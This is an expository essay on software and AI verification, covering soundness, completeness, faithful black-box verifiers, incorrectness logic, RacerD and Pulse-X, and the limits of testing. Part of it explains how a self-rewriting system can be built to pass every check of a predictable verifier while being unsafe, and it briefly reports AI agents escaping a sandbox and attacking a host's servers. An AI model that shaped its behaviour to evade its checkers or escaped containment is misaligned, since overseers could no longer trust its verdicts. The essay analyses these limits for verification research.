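# What it means to trust a verifier: faithfulness, false rejection, and the gap between a passed check and a correct system

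## Verifiers, verdicts and the two kinds of error

Verification means finding out whether a system meets a stated requirement. The system may be a computer program, a trained neural network or a machine, and the requirement may be that a program never reads another program's memory, or that a train never moves with its doors open. A *verifier* is a procedure that examines the system, or evidence about it, and returns a verdict. Test suites, proof checkers and human inspectors are all verifiers. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, counts individual mathematicians, the mathematical community and automated proof checkers as verifiers, along with procedures that check software or the behaviour of AI systems.

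People use a verifier's verdict to decide, for example, whether a hospital should install a piece of software or an engineer should rework it. Whether that decision is justified depends on what the verdict entitles them to believe, which can differ greatly between a "safe" and an "unsafe" verdict from the same verifier.

### A dosing program

Suppose a program computes doses of a drug. Its input is any natural number, which might encode a patient's weight, age and test results, and its output is a dose in milligrams. The hospital's only requirement is that the program never output more than 100.

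Here the program is the *system* and the requirement is the *property*. The program is *safe* when it meets the property on every input, so a single input that produces a dose of 101 makes it unsafe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses the same convention. The convention is strict because a program that overdoses on one input in a billion counts as unsafe, as does one that overdoses on every input. It is also narrow. A program that outputs 0 for every patient is safe in this sense, because the property sets no minimum dose.

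A verifier can return three verdicts on the dosing program: "safe" (an *acceptance*), "unsafe" (a *rejection*) and "don't know" (an *abstention*). SV-COMP, a yearly competition between programs that verify other programs, uses all three. Its *Call for Participation* defines TRUE as meaning that no path through the program violates the specification, and FALSE as meaning that some path does. UNKNOWN covers everything else, including cases where the verifier crashes or times out. Many verifiers, however, have only two verdicts. If the hospital must either accept or refuse software, "don't know" keeps the dosing program out just as "unsafe" would, so the abstention counts as a rejection.

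### Four outcomes

The program is either safe or unsafe, and the verifier either accepts it or rejects it. That makes four cases.

| | The system is safe | The system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **The verifier accepts** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| **The verifier rejects** | false rejection | correct rejection |

A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts an unsafe system, so the top right cell stays empty. It is *complete* if it accepts every safe system, so the bottom left cell stays empty. Both properties cover every system the verifier might ever face, so one correct verdict on one dosing program doesn't show that the verifier is sound or complete.

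A verifier can be sound simply by rejecting everything, or complete by accepting everything, as Bertrand Meyer points out in *Soundness and Completeness*. Achieving both is hard, and a theorem of computability theory rules it out for most interesting properties of programs.

Which error is worse depends on what the verdict is for. SV-COMP penalizes a false acceptance twice as heavily as a false rejection (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). A verifier earns 2 points for correctly reporting that a program satisfies its property and 1 point for correctly finding a violation. It loses 32 points for declaring an incorrect program correct and 16 for reporting a violation where there is none, so one false acceptance cancels sixteen correct ones. UNKNOWN scores zero, so a verifier does best to return it when its analysis is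 inconclusive. Meyer also ranks a missed error as the greater harm, but warns that programmers soon abandon a tool that gives them too many false alarms.

### Why "false positive" is a bad name for either error

The usual words for the two errors are "false positive" and "false negative", and they mean opposite things to different people.

Software testers look for defects, so for them a positive result means a defect was found. The *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing*, from the international testing qualifications board ISTQB, defines a false-positive result as one that reports a defect where none exists, and gives "false-fail" as a synonym. *False Positive*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency NIST, likewise includes an alert that wrongly indicates a vulnerability. A testing tool that flags a safe dosing program as defective has therefore produced a false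 positive.

People who certify things look for correctness, so they call a pass a positive result. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey the automatic checkers that reward a language model for correct answers during training. They call an incorrect answer that the checker rewards a false positive, and a correct answer that it rejects a false negative. In this usage, the flagged dosing program is a false *negative*.

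Neither camp is mistaken. Meyer traces their disagreement to a choice made before any analysis, about which cases count as desirable and which as violations. His example is dead code, which is code that can never run. Suppose an analysis wrongly reports some live code as dead. If the analysis belongs to a tool that warns programmers about bad style, the error is a false alarm and the tool is incomplete. If it belongs to a compiler that deletes dead code to make programs faster, the same error removes code the program needs, so the analysis is unsound.

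Like "positive", "sound" is ambiguous unless we know what is being claimed. Yannis Smaragdakis, of the University of Athens, defines a sound analysis as one whose claim implies the truth. Soundness therefore rules out false alarms if the claim is "this program has a bug", but missed bugs if the claim is "this program is free of such errors". For a verifier, the relevant claim is the acceptance, as in the definition of "sound" given above. "False acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid the ambiguity because each term includes the verdict that was wrong.

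### Watching a program and reading it

Verifiers also differ in the information they use. A *black-box verifier* uses only the system's behaviour on chosen inputs. For example, it runs the dosing program on some numbers and compares the resulting doses with 100. The inputs it tries form its *observation window*, which is always finite. Gumbau Mezquita defines a bounded verification scheme as one that computes its verdict solely from the system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. Two programs that behave alike on that set therefore get the same verdict, whatever they do elsewhere.

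A *program-reading verifier* examines the code, or a proof about the code. Say the dosing program consists of these three instructions:

1. Set the dose to 0.
2. Repeat as many times as the input number: if the dose is below 100, add 1 to it.
3. Output the dose.

For an input of 40 the program outputs 40, and for any input of 100 or more it outputs 100. A black-box verifier that tests inputs 0 to 999 would find a thousand acceptable doses but would not check input 1,000. A program-reading verifier can cover all of the infinitely many inputs without running the program on any of them. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to find an *invariant*: a statement that is true at the start, stays true through every step, and rules out a violation. "The dose is at most 100" works here. It is true at the start, when the dose is 0. The second instruction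 adds 1 only to a dose below 100, and since doses are whole numbers, the result cannot exceed 100. The third instruction outputs that same dose.

Suppose we add the line "if the input is 5,000, output 500" to the program. The black-box verifier with its window of 0 to 999 receives the same evidence as before. The program-reading verifier can read this line, and the invariant no longer covers every output.

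Reading code does not guarantee a good verdict. A tired colleague who skims the three instructions can get the verdict wrong. For a program of a million lines, an automatic verifier may search for an invariant, fail to find one and abstain, even though the program is safe. But only a verifier with access to the code has a basis for reasoning about inputs that nobody has tried.

### Safety properties

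*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) precisely defines a class of requirements that includes "never output more than 100". It models a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program stops. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set.

Informally, a *safety property* requires that some "bad thing" never happens. For the formal version, let σ be a run, let σᵢ be its first i states, and let β be any continuation. P is a safety property if, for every run σ,

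σ violates P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢ followed by β violates P.

Any run that breaks the property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. For example, once the dosing program has output 101, no later output can make that run satisfy the property.

Other requirements, such as "the program eventually outputs a dose", are what Alpern and Schneider call *liveness properties*, which require a "good thing" to happen at some time. A program that has run for an hour without producing a dose has not yet broken this requirement, because the dose may still come, and the same is true however long it runs. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For an ordinary program, full correctness combines the safety property that it never finishes with a wrong answer and the liveness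 property that it does finish. A dosing program that hangs forever on every input is useless to a patient, but it counts as safe because it never outputs more than 100.

Because a violation has an identifiable point, it is possible to write down what "unsafe" and "safe" amount to. Kang and Kim do this with a relation Viol(P, x, s), which holds when running program P on input x for s steps produces a violation. For the dosing program it holds when a dose above 100 has come out within s steps. The step count s is there so that anyone can check the relation in a limited time: run the program for s steps, then stop and look. The two statements are:

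- P is unsafe: ∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s). There is an input and a number of steps at which a violation has occurred.
- P is safe: ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s). For every input and every number of steps, no violation has occurred.

Logicians call statements of the first form Σ₁ and statements of the second form Π₁, hence the title of Kang and Kim's paper. One bad run proves a statement of the first form. If input 5,000 produces a dose of 500, anyone who doubts it can enter 5,000 and see. A statement of the second form is about all runs, and even a billion good runs don't show what happens on the next input. Kang and Kim cite Edsger Dijkstra's 1970 remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

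A finite list of good runs does prove safety in one case, when the list is known to be complete. Suppose the hospital's device has a keypad that accepts only the numbers 0 to 999, and the program starts afresh each time. Then a tester can check every case by trying all thousand inputs and waiting for each run to finish. Testers call this exhaustive testing. In principle it works for any real computer, since a machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states. But real machines have billions of bits, and as Kang and Kim note, nobody can work through that many states.

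The asymmetry is older than computing. Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* opens with the problem that observations are singular statements, scientific theories are universal ones, and the step from the first to the second has no obvious justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* repeats the standard illustration that no number of white swans conclusively verifies that all swans are white. A program, however, has a text that fixes everything it will do, which is why the invariant above could prove a universal statement that no series of observations could.

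Kang and Kim apply the distinction to an incident from July 2026, when agents built on an unreleased OpenAI research model broke out of a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. "The sandbox is never escaped" is a safety property. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, and those tests were good runs. The agents then got out through the component that supplied software packages by chaining vulnerabilities that no test had covered, and that one escape was enough to refute the property.

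### Trusting one kind of verdict

Trusting a verifier here means relying on a given kind of verdict from it to be right. A doctor who uses the dosing program because a verifier accepted it is relying on the verifier's acceptances, while a manager who scraps the program because the verifier rejected it is relying on its rejections. It can be reasonable to trust one kind of verdict and not the other.

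A verifier is sound if everything it accepts is safe, so soundness justifies trust in its acceptances. It is complete if it accepts everything that is safe. When the only verdicts are accept and reject, everything a complete verifier rejects is unsafe, so completeness justifies trust in its rejections. Course slides from the University of Washington sort real tools in this way. Verification tools give a firm verdict only when they report "program is right"; otherwise they report "program might be wrong". Linters, which scan code for known mistakes, give a firm verdict only when they report "program is wrong"; otherwise they report "program might be right".

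Counting abstentions as rejections makes the second kind of trust less clear. Suppose a verifier accepts the dosing program only when it finds a proof. It may then reject the program because it found an input that produces a dose above 100, or only because it ran out of time. If the verifier reports that input with its verdict, the manager can run the program on it and need not trust the verifier. Without the input, a rejection may mean only that the verifier found no proof.

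The reverse is true of a black-box verifier that rejects only when it has seen a dose above 100. Its rejections are right, because one bad run refutes safety, but its acceptances also cover behaviour it has not seen. Gumbau Mezquita calls a verifier faithful if it accepts whenever all the behaviour it observes is correct. He similarly concludes that people can trust a faithful verifier not to call correct behaviour incorrect, but cannot in general trust that a system is correct because the verifier accepted it.

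## Faithfulness: rejecting only on an observed fault

Gumbau Mezquita defines faithfulness only for black-box verifiers, so he first fixes what such a verifier may use. His Definition 11 describes a *bounded verification scheme* as a triple (V, O, τ):

- O is the observation window. For each stage t, O(t) is a finite set of inputs, and an algorithm can work out which inputs are in it.
- V is the verdict. V(M, P) depends only on how the system M behaves on the inputs in O(t), where P is the property.
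- τ is a time limit. V has to return its verdict within τ(t) steps.

The stages matter for systems that rewrite themselves, which are the paper's main concern. The dosing program never changes, so we can drop t and let O stand for one finite set of inputs.

The property must also consist of a separate condition P(w) for each input w. For the dosing program, P(w) is "the dose for input w is at most 100", and the program is safe exactly when P(w) holds for every w.

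By Definition 12, a scheme is *faithful* if the following holds for every system M:

if M's behaviour on w satisfies P(w) for every w in O, then V(M, P) = True.

"True" means the verifier accepts. Gumbau Mezquita writes that a faithful verifier "does not reject evidence that is, by its own lights, entirely correct". For example, a tester is faithful if they run the dosing program on the inputs 0 to 999 and reject it only after seeing a dose above 100.

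### Every rejection points to a real fault

By contraposition, Definition 12 means that if V(M, P) is anything other than True, then M violates P(w) for at least one w in O. A single violation makes a system unsafe, so a faithful verifier rejects only unsafe systems. It therefore accepts every safe system, which means it is complete.

This covers abstentions too, because "don't know" is not True. A faithful verifier can't abstain on a window in which everything was correct. It matters little if the verifier doesn't report which input went wrong, because the window is finite and a manager who doubts a rejection can run the same inputs again to find the fault.

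For black-box verifiers the converse holds as well: an unfaithful one rejects some safe system. Suppose a tester runs the inputs 0 to 999 and rejects any program whose average dose is above 90, on the grounds that it doses too aggressively. Let M be a program that outputs 100 on all thousand inputs. Every dose is acceptable, yet the tester rejects M. M itself may or may not be safe, since nobody has looked at input 1,000. But we can build a second program, M′, that is certainly safe:

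1. On inputs 0 to 999, M′ outputs what M outputs.
2. On every other input, M′ outputs 0.

The tester receives the same thousand doses from M′ as from M, so it rejects M′ too, which is a false rejection. The same construction works for any property that some system satisfies, with that system's outputs in place of the zeros. It also works if the tester chooses each input after seeing the previous output, because M′ returns the same outputs as M and so receives the same inputs.

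Faithfulness and completeness are therefore the same thing for a black-box verifier. Gumbau Mezquita's Proposition 4 comes close to this result, but it calls M "genuinely safe" when all we know is that M behaved correctly inside the window. M′ fills that gap. (The proposition's further claim, that unfaithful verifiers add no ground for trust, is a separate matter.)

The equivalence depends on judging each output separately. Suppose the hospital also required that a heavier patient never get a smaller dose than a lighter one. Two doses could then each be acceptable alone but break the requirement together. We can repair the definition by counting as a fault any set of outputs that no safe system could produce, and both halves of the argument still hold.

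It also depends on the verifier being unable to read the program. A verifier that could read programs might reject M because of a line that produces an overdose at input 5,000, and accept M′, which has no such line. Rejecting M would be correct, even though M has a perfect record on the inputs 0 to 999.

### Hard cases

A verifier that accepts everything is faithful. Definition 12 only lists circumstances in which a verifier must accept, and this one always does.

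A faithful verifier also has to accept every system when the window O contains no inputs, because no system has failed on any input in O. An inspector who runs nothing has no basis for treating two programs differently, so they must either accept them all or reject them all, and only accepting them all is faithful.

A faithful verifier may accept a system after observing a fault. For example, a tester that tolerates up to three overdoses in a thousand runs can still be faithful, because Definition 12 applies only when every observed output is correct. So an observed fault is necessary for a rejection but doesn't force one. For a given window, the strictest faithful verifier rejects on every fault it observes, since a stricter one would have to reject a system whose observed outputs were all correct.

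A time limit can make a tester unfaithful. Suppose the dosing program takes an hour on input 700 and then returns 100, an acceptable dose. A tester that waits a minute and then rejects is unfaithful, because the program's behaviour on 700 satisfies P(700), even though the tester never saw the result. Definition 11 doesn't resolve this, because it limits the verifier's time but not the system's. Whatever limit we choose, some correct program will need longer.

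The tester could accept whenever time runs out, which keeps it faithful but passes programs whose output it hasn't seen. The hospital could instead add the deadline to the property, making it "outputs a dose of at most 100 within one minute". A late answer is then an observed fault, and the slow program no longer counts as safe. The tester could also abstain, which avoids calling the slow program unsafe. But if an abstention counts as a rejection, the program is still kept out even though nobody has seen it do anything wrong.

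The last case is an error in the rule that judges single outputs. Suppose the rule should flag outputs of "more than 100", but someone types "100 or more". The dosing program outputs exactly 100 for every input from 100 upwards, so the tester flags 900 of its thousand outputs and rejects a safe program. Under its own rule, the tester has observed 900 faults, and Gumbau Mezquita's gloss might suggest that it is faithful. But the formal definition refers to P(w), the actual requirement, so the tester is unfaithful. The formal definition must take precedence, since otherwise a faithful verifier could reject safe systems and the argument above would fail.

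The opposite mistake, a rule that is too loose, doesn't make a tester unfaithful. A tester with a limit of 1,000 instead of 100 lets doses of 500 through, but it never rejects a correct program. To know that a tester is faithful, we need to know both that it rejects only when its rule flags an output and that the rule never flags a correct output.

### What faithfulness is not

Soundness restricts which systems a verifier may accept, and a faithful verifier can be as unsound as the one that accepts everything. Completeness concerns how a verifier treats safe systems, and it can be defined even for a verifier with no observation window. Researchers who translate mathematics into formal language call a translation faithful when it means the same as the original. In research on language models, a model's stated reasoning is called faithful when it reflects how the model reached its answer.

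### Analysers that report only real bugs

Definition 12 doesn't apply directly to a verifier that reads programs, because it may never run them. The guarantee about rejections still holds, so any bug the verifier reports is real.

Many program-reading verifiers offer the opposite guarantee. They compute an *over-approximation*, a set of outcomes that includes everything the program can do and usually some things it can't. The program is safe if nothing in the set is bad, but a bad outcome in the set may be one the program can't reach. An analyser of this kind generally cannot back up a verdict of FALSE and so usually returns UNKNOWN, as *Beyond Locks and Thread IDs* (2026) explains when discussing SV-COMP verdicts.

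An *under-approximation* contains only outcomes that the program can produce, though perhaps not all of them. A bad outcome in this set is a real bug, but the absence of one doesn't prove that the program has no bugs. *On Algebra of Program Correctness and Incorrectness* classes testing as under-approximate. This fits the definition, since every output a tester sees is one that the program produced.

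### Incorrectness logic

Peter O'Hearn, of Facebook and University College London, made under-approximation into a method of proof in *Incorrectness logic* (2019). His model was the logic that Tony Hoare published in 1969 for proving programs correct. Both logics use statements called triples, which consist of a description p of the states before a piece of code c runs, the code itself, and a description q of the states afterwards:

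- Hoare's triple {p} c {q}: every state that c can end in, starting from p, is in q.
- O'Hearn's triple [p] c [q]: every state in q is one that c can end in, starting from p.

In O'Hearn's triple, p is the *presumption* and q is the *result*. The triple means that for every state σ′ in q, there is a state σ in p such that running c from σ can end in σ′ (Bruni and Gori, 2024, *Program analysis*, lecture slides). The result is labelled "ok" for normal termination or "er" for an error. If an "er" result contains any state, some real run of the program ends in that error.

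The four-line version of the dosing program below has a bug. The program caps the dose only when the input n is below 5,000.

1. Set dose to n.
2. If n < 5,000 and dose > 100, set dose to 100.
3. If dose > 100, stop with an error.
4. Output dose.

To prove the bug is real, we start from "n is any natural number" and track the states the program can reach.

| After line | States the program can reach |
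|---|---|
| 1 | dose = n |
| 2 | n ≥ 5,000 and dose = n |
| 3 | er: n ≥ 5,000 and dose = n |

At line 2 we kept only the inputs that escape the cap. Line 4 never runs for those inputs, because the error stops the program first. The finished triple has "n is any natural number" as its presumption and "er: n ≥ 5,000 and dose = n" as its result, so it proves infinitely many overdoses at once. O'Hearn had this kind of reasoning in mind, where a programmer may ask whether a program will crash on a large string without saying which string.

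The result must include only reachable states. "er: dose > 100" would be wrong here because it includes the state where n is 7 and the dose is 500, and no run ends in that state. In Hoare's logic, this loose description of the final states would be fine.

That difference shows up in the *rule of consequence*, which is used to adapt a triple already proved. Hoare's rule lets us shrink p and enlarge q in {p} c {q}. O'Hearn's rule instead lets us enlarge p and shrink q in [p] c [q]. If c can reach every state in q from p, it can also reach every state in any part of q from any set that contains p. We could therefore shrink the result in our example to "er: n = 5,000 and dose = 5,000", which amounts to a single failing test.

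Shrinking the result makes the logic practical for large programs. *Outcome Logic* (2023) gives the example of a program that requests memory and writes to it. The request may succeed or fail, and someone who wants to report the crash can keep the failure and drop the success. In a slide that Bruni and Gori reproduce, O'Hearn explains that a correctness proof may omit details along a path but has to cover all the paths, while an incorrectness proof may omit whole paths but has to keep the details along the ones it includes.

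A result that breaks the requirement refutes the claim that the program is correct. O'Hearn calls this the *principle of denial*, and it serves the same purpose as the reversed version of Definition 12. A triple with an empty result is trivially true of every program, because an empty result contains no unreachable states, and *The Program Logic of Abstract Interpretation* (2026) shows that such a triple is always derivable. An analyser that derived only empty results would never report a bug, much like a verifier that accepts everything.

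O'Hearn proved that every derivable triple is true and, under mild conditions, that every true triple is derivable, given an oracle that decides which descriptions of states imply which others. So any bug of this kind has a proof in the logic, but a person or a tool still has to find that proof.

### The true positives theorem

O'Hearn had worked on a guarantee of this kind before he published the logic. A *data race* occurs when two threads of a program use the same memory location at the same time, at least one of them writes to it, and no lock prevents this. Facebook's analyser RacerD looks for data races in Java code without running it. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey, 2018) reports that Facebook's developers had fixed over 2,500 races that RacerD found, and had relied on it while converting the Android app's screen-drawing code from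 one thread to many.

RacerD misses some races, and its developers twice tried to make it miss fewer. Both attempts produced so many false alarms that neither reached production. Gorogiannis and colleagues wondered instead why so few of RacerD's existing reports were false. They conjectured a *true positives theorem*: under certain assumptions, the analyser reports no false positives. (A false positive here is a false rejection.)

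They proved it for a modified analyser, RacerDX. Suppose one method reads b.f, the field f of an object b, while holding a lock, and another writes to b.f without the lock. If the second method first replaces b with a new object, the two methods touch different memory and can't race, although they appear to. RacerDX therefore reports a race only when the path b.f is *stable*, meaning that neither method reads or writes a shorter part of the path, in this case b. A stable path leads to the same address throughout the run.

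The theorem concerns two accesses whose paths are stable and go through the same fields. If at least one access is a write and at most one of the threads holds the lock, the two threads race from some starting state under some order of execution, and the proof constructs that state and order.

The assumptions describe a simplified version of Java:

- All objects belong to one class.
- There are exactly two threads and one lock, and every "lock" has a matching "unlock".
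- There are no global variables, and every local variable gets a value before its first use.
- The program never destroys an object.
- No method calls itself, directly or through other methods.
- Every branch and every loop can go either way, whatever its condition.

The last assumption matters most. Suppose a method writes to b.f only when a flag is on, and the flag is never on while another thread is reading b.f. No race can happen in the real program. But both branches are possible in the simplified language, so RacerDX may report a race, and that report would count as true under the theorem. Gorogiannis and colleagues justify the assumption on the grounds that most of Facebook's product code doesn't use conditions to avoid races. Some of it does, including the user-interface library Litho, and RacerD can raise false alarms there.

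The theorem doesn't hold for RacerD itself, so it doesn't cover the 2,500 fixed races. RacerDX is more cautious and made roughly 10 to 57% fewer reports than RacerD on a set of open-source Java projects. Gorogiannis and colleagues argue that it would still have found thousands of bugs if Facebook had deployed it from the start. That seems likely, but nobody has tried it. They also point out that an analyser can satisfy a true positives theorem by never reporting anything, so a count of bugs found should accompany the theorem.

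Proofs about analysers are rare. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 security analysers and found only 19 papers that supported their analysis with formal proofs. Only eight of those proved what the survey calls soundness, meaning no false alarms and no missed bugs.

### From the theorem to working tools

*Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) presents Pulse-X, an analyser based on O'Hearn's logic from the start. Its designers had to decide which provable errors to report. A function that writes to whatever address it receives will crash if the address is invalid, but passing a valid address is usually the caller's responsibility. Pulse-X mostly reports *manifest* errors, which can occur however the rest of the program calls the function. Le and colleagues prove that if a function has a manifest error and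 the program can reach that function, then some run of the whole program ends in the error.

Pulse-X found 15 new bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A maintainer dismissed one as a false alarm, thinking that the memory-allocation function involved always stops the program when memory runs out. The report's error trace led to a second function with the same name that didn't stop the program, and the maintainer then accepted the bug.

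A more recent relative, Pulse∞, looks for programs that never stop. No faithful black-box verifier could reject a program for this, because termination is a liveness property and no finite run can violate one. Pulse∞ instead analyzes the code to find a loop that returns to an earlier state. For example, if x is 1 and a loop adds 1 to y while x isn't zero, the loop runs forever because its condition depends only on x, which never changes.

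In *Non-Termination Proving*, Vanegue, Villard and colleagues (2025) ran Pulse∞ on more than 100 million lines of code and found over 30 previously unknown bugs. The theory behind the tool guarantees no false positives, but of the 280 alerts it raised about loops in 50 million lines of open-source code, they count 203 as false positives. Another 38 were bugs, and 36 were loops that are meant to run forever, such as one that waits for the next event. Vanegue and colleagues attribute the false positives to things the theory takes for granted, for example the behaviour of library functions whose code the tool never analysed.

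They describe this number as very small for the scale of the experiment. It is small per line of code, but a developer who opened one of these alerts at random would probably find nothing wrong. A separate check for functions that call themselves forever did much better at Meta, where it stopped tens of faulty functions within a few weeks with virtually no false positives. On the open-source code, it raised seven alerts, one of which pointed to a bug.

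In *Mizzle*, Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti (2026) ask for a proof of each bug instead of a theorem about the tool that finds it. They are concerned with bug reports from language models, which have become so numerous and so often wrong that the open-source project curl announced it was closing its bug bounty program. Nobody can prove that a language model never raises a false alarm, so they require the model to attach a proof written in an incorrectness logic. The proof assistant Rocq then checks that proof. They have also proved in Rocq that the logic never justifies a false alarm and that every incorrect execution has a proof in it.

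The paper's opening example is a shared list to which two threads each add an item. In an unlucky order of steps, one thread overwrites the other's item. On an ordinary eight-core computer, this often takes more than a thousand runs to happen, so a developer who tries to reproduce the bug may well conclude that it doesn't exist. A proof specifies the unlucky order and shows that the program can follow it. In the evaluation, a language model proved the existence of bugs that the researchers had planted, at an average cost of less than a dollar each, and found and proved two previously unknown bugs in a published library. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the OCaml programming language. In that model, all threads see changes to memory in the same order, so Mizzle can't certify bugs that arise only when threads see those changes in different orders.

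## Why passing every check does not make a system correct

When a faithful verifier rejects a system, the system has a real fault, but acceptance does not guarantee that a system is correct. Theorem 9 in Gumbau Mezquita's paper concerns a system that repeatedly rewrites itself while a faithful verifier checks each new version. According to the theorem, for any such verifier there is a system that passes every check and violates the property being checked at every stage.

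### Building a program around the window

Suppose a tester checks the dosing program in stages, and at stage t runs the inputs 0 to t. The proof then goes like this:

1. Work out the window. The tester has settled on the scheme in advance, so whoever builds the program can compute which inputs stage t covers.
2. Write a program that outputs 50 for every input up to t and 500 for every input above t.
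3. Let the tester run it. All the observed doses are 50, so a faithful tester has to accept.
4. Look at input t + 1, which the tester didn't run. It produces a dose of 500, so the program is unsafe.
5. Before the next stage, let the program raise its own threshold by one. The tester's window also grows by one, and steps 3 and 4 apply again.

| Stage | Inputs the tester runs | Doses the tester sees | First overdose |
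|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | input 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 50, 50 | input 2 |
| 999 | 0 to 999 | a thousand doses of 50 | input 1,000 |

At every stage, the tester's record is perfect even though the program is wrong on infinitely many inputs. Gumbau Mezquita therefore limits trust to the verifier's rejections: "we can trust that a faithful V will not call correct behaviour incorrect".

### A missing premise

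The theorem requires that some programs satisfy the property and others violate it, and that a program that never outputs anything violates it. The dosing property doesn't meet the second condition, because a program with no output never outputs more than 100 and so satisfies the property. The construction worked anyway, so the proof doesn't need that condition.

Theorem 9 does need a further condition, which it leaves out. Suppose the property is "on input 0, output 0" and the tester's window is {0} at every stage. Both stated conditions hold, because some programs output 0 on input 0 and others don't, and a silent program violates the property. A tester that accepts a program exactly when it outputs 0 on input 0 is faithful, and its verdicts are all correct, because a program's behavior on other inputs can't violate the property. (As before, the tester needs a deadline to handle programs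 that hang on input 0.) Theorem 9 implies that this tester accepts some unsafe system, but no such system exists.

The error is in step 2, where the builder picks a forbidden output for each input outside the window. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a finite window always leaves some inputs unobserved, but that doesn't mean a system can do anything wrong on them. The condition about silent programs guarantees that a violation is possible somewhere, and in the example that violation is inside the window.

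To repair the theorem, we can require that every window leave out at least one input on which some output would violate the property. An algorithm must also be able to find that input and output, so that the program can carry out its own rewriting. The original proof makes the system wrong on every such input, but one is enough. The dosing property meets this condition for every finite window, since a program can output an overdose for any input. Most requirements that people might place on a general-purpose system would also meet it, so the theorem loses little generality.

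### One unchanging program is enough

A program doesn't have to modify itself to pass every check and still be incorrect. If the window is always 0 to 999, the earlier program that outputs 500 only on input 5,000 passes every check without changing.

Self-modification matters only if the test windows keep growing until they have covered every input. Suppose a program has a fault at input 5,000. A tester who runs inputs 0 to t at stage t finds the fault at stage 5,000 and rejects the program, provided they reject on every fault they see. To escape such a tester forever, the program has to keep moving its fault to inputs the tester has not yet reached.

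This does little to help a hospital that has to decide at a particular stage. At stage 4,999 the tester has 5,000 correct doses and no sign that the next one will be 500. The tester's verdict on an unchanging program will eventually be right and stay right, but nobody can tell from the tests whether that has happened.

### Stricter verifiers have the same gap

The argument also holds for unfaithful testers. The unfaithful tester from earlier runs the inputs 0 to 999 and rejects any program whose average dose is above 90. This tester accepts a program that outputs 50 on every input. They must also accept a program that outputs 500 on input 1,000 and 50 on everything else, because the two programs output the same doses on the inputs tested.

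In general, let V be any black-box verifier that accepts at least one system M. Let w be an input that V didn't try on M and on which some output would violate the property. We can build a system M* as follows:

- On w, M* gives the forbidden output.
- On every other input, M* does what M does.

Suppose a black-box verifier V accepts a system M, and let M* be a system that behaves like M inside the window V can observe but commits a violation outside it. V sees the same behaviour from both systems, even if it chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs, so it also accepts M*, which is unsafe. Therefore, as long as violations remain possible outside the window, a black-box verifier is sound only if it rejects every system.

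Gumbau Mezquita uses almost the same construction in his Proposition 3, where a system rewrites itself so that it fails on one unobserved input and the verdict stays the same. He treats unfaithful verifiers separately because, he argues, they fail more directly, by rejecting correct behaviour. But they also accept incorrect behaviour. A stricter tester may well catch more bad programs in practice, but it still can't guarantee that a program is correct for doses it hasn't seen.

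### Testing every input

Passing every check establishes that a system is correct only when it cannot fail on an unchecked input. For most properties, that means testing every input, and whether this is practical depends on how many there are.

If the dosing program takes a 32-bit number, it has 2³² possible inputs, or about 4.3 billion. At a million tests a second, testing them all takes about 72 minutes. A 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible values, and testing them all would take about 585 years even at a billion tests a second. Ten thousand machines running in parallel at that speed could finish in three weeks. If the program takes two 64-bit numbers, the same machines would need about 10¹⁸ years.

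A program with memory is even harder to test exhaustively. Suppose it accepts only the numbers 0 to 999 but stores something about each patient that can affect later doses. Each test case is then a sequence of patients, and there are 10³⁰ sequences of ten. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 30 trillion years.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way for regulators to certify AI systems, includes exhaustive counting as an option for small input spaces. This method requires no assumptions about which inputs are likely, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the input. For larger input spaces, certainty requires reading the program and finding a proof that covers all inputs at once. Without such a proof, a tester can still learn something from a well-chosen sample.

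### Tests drawn at random

The construction in Theorem 9 requires the builder to know the window before writing the program. A tester can prevent this by drawing the inputs at random after the program is finished.

The stage-999 program from the table is correct on the inputs 0 to 999 and wrong on everything above. If the hospital's patients produce inputs spread evenly between 0 and 9,999, the program overdoses nine patients in ten. A tester who draws ten inputs at random from the same range has a one in ten billion chance of drawing only inputs below 1,000.

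Gumbau Mezquita describes a routine in which developers certify a system at 99.9% confidence, let it change, and certify it again. He argues that this turns an impossibility into a hidden risk, because a system can pass every test in a suite and fail just outside it. But his argument relies on the suite consisting of the inputs 0 to t, which a builder can predict. If the developers draw a fresh random sample after every change, a system that is often wrong will almost certainly fail, though one that is rarely wrong may well pass.

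We can work out how rarely. Let p be the probability that a randomly drawn input produces a failure. If the draws are independent, the probability that n tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now suppose that all n did pass, and look for the value of p at which such luck would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, if n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A thousand random tests without an overdose therefore give a bound of 0.3%. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would produce no failures. It isn't the probability that this particular program's rate is below 0.3%, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

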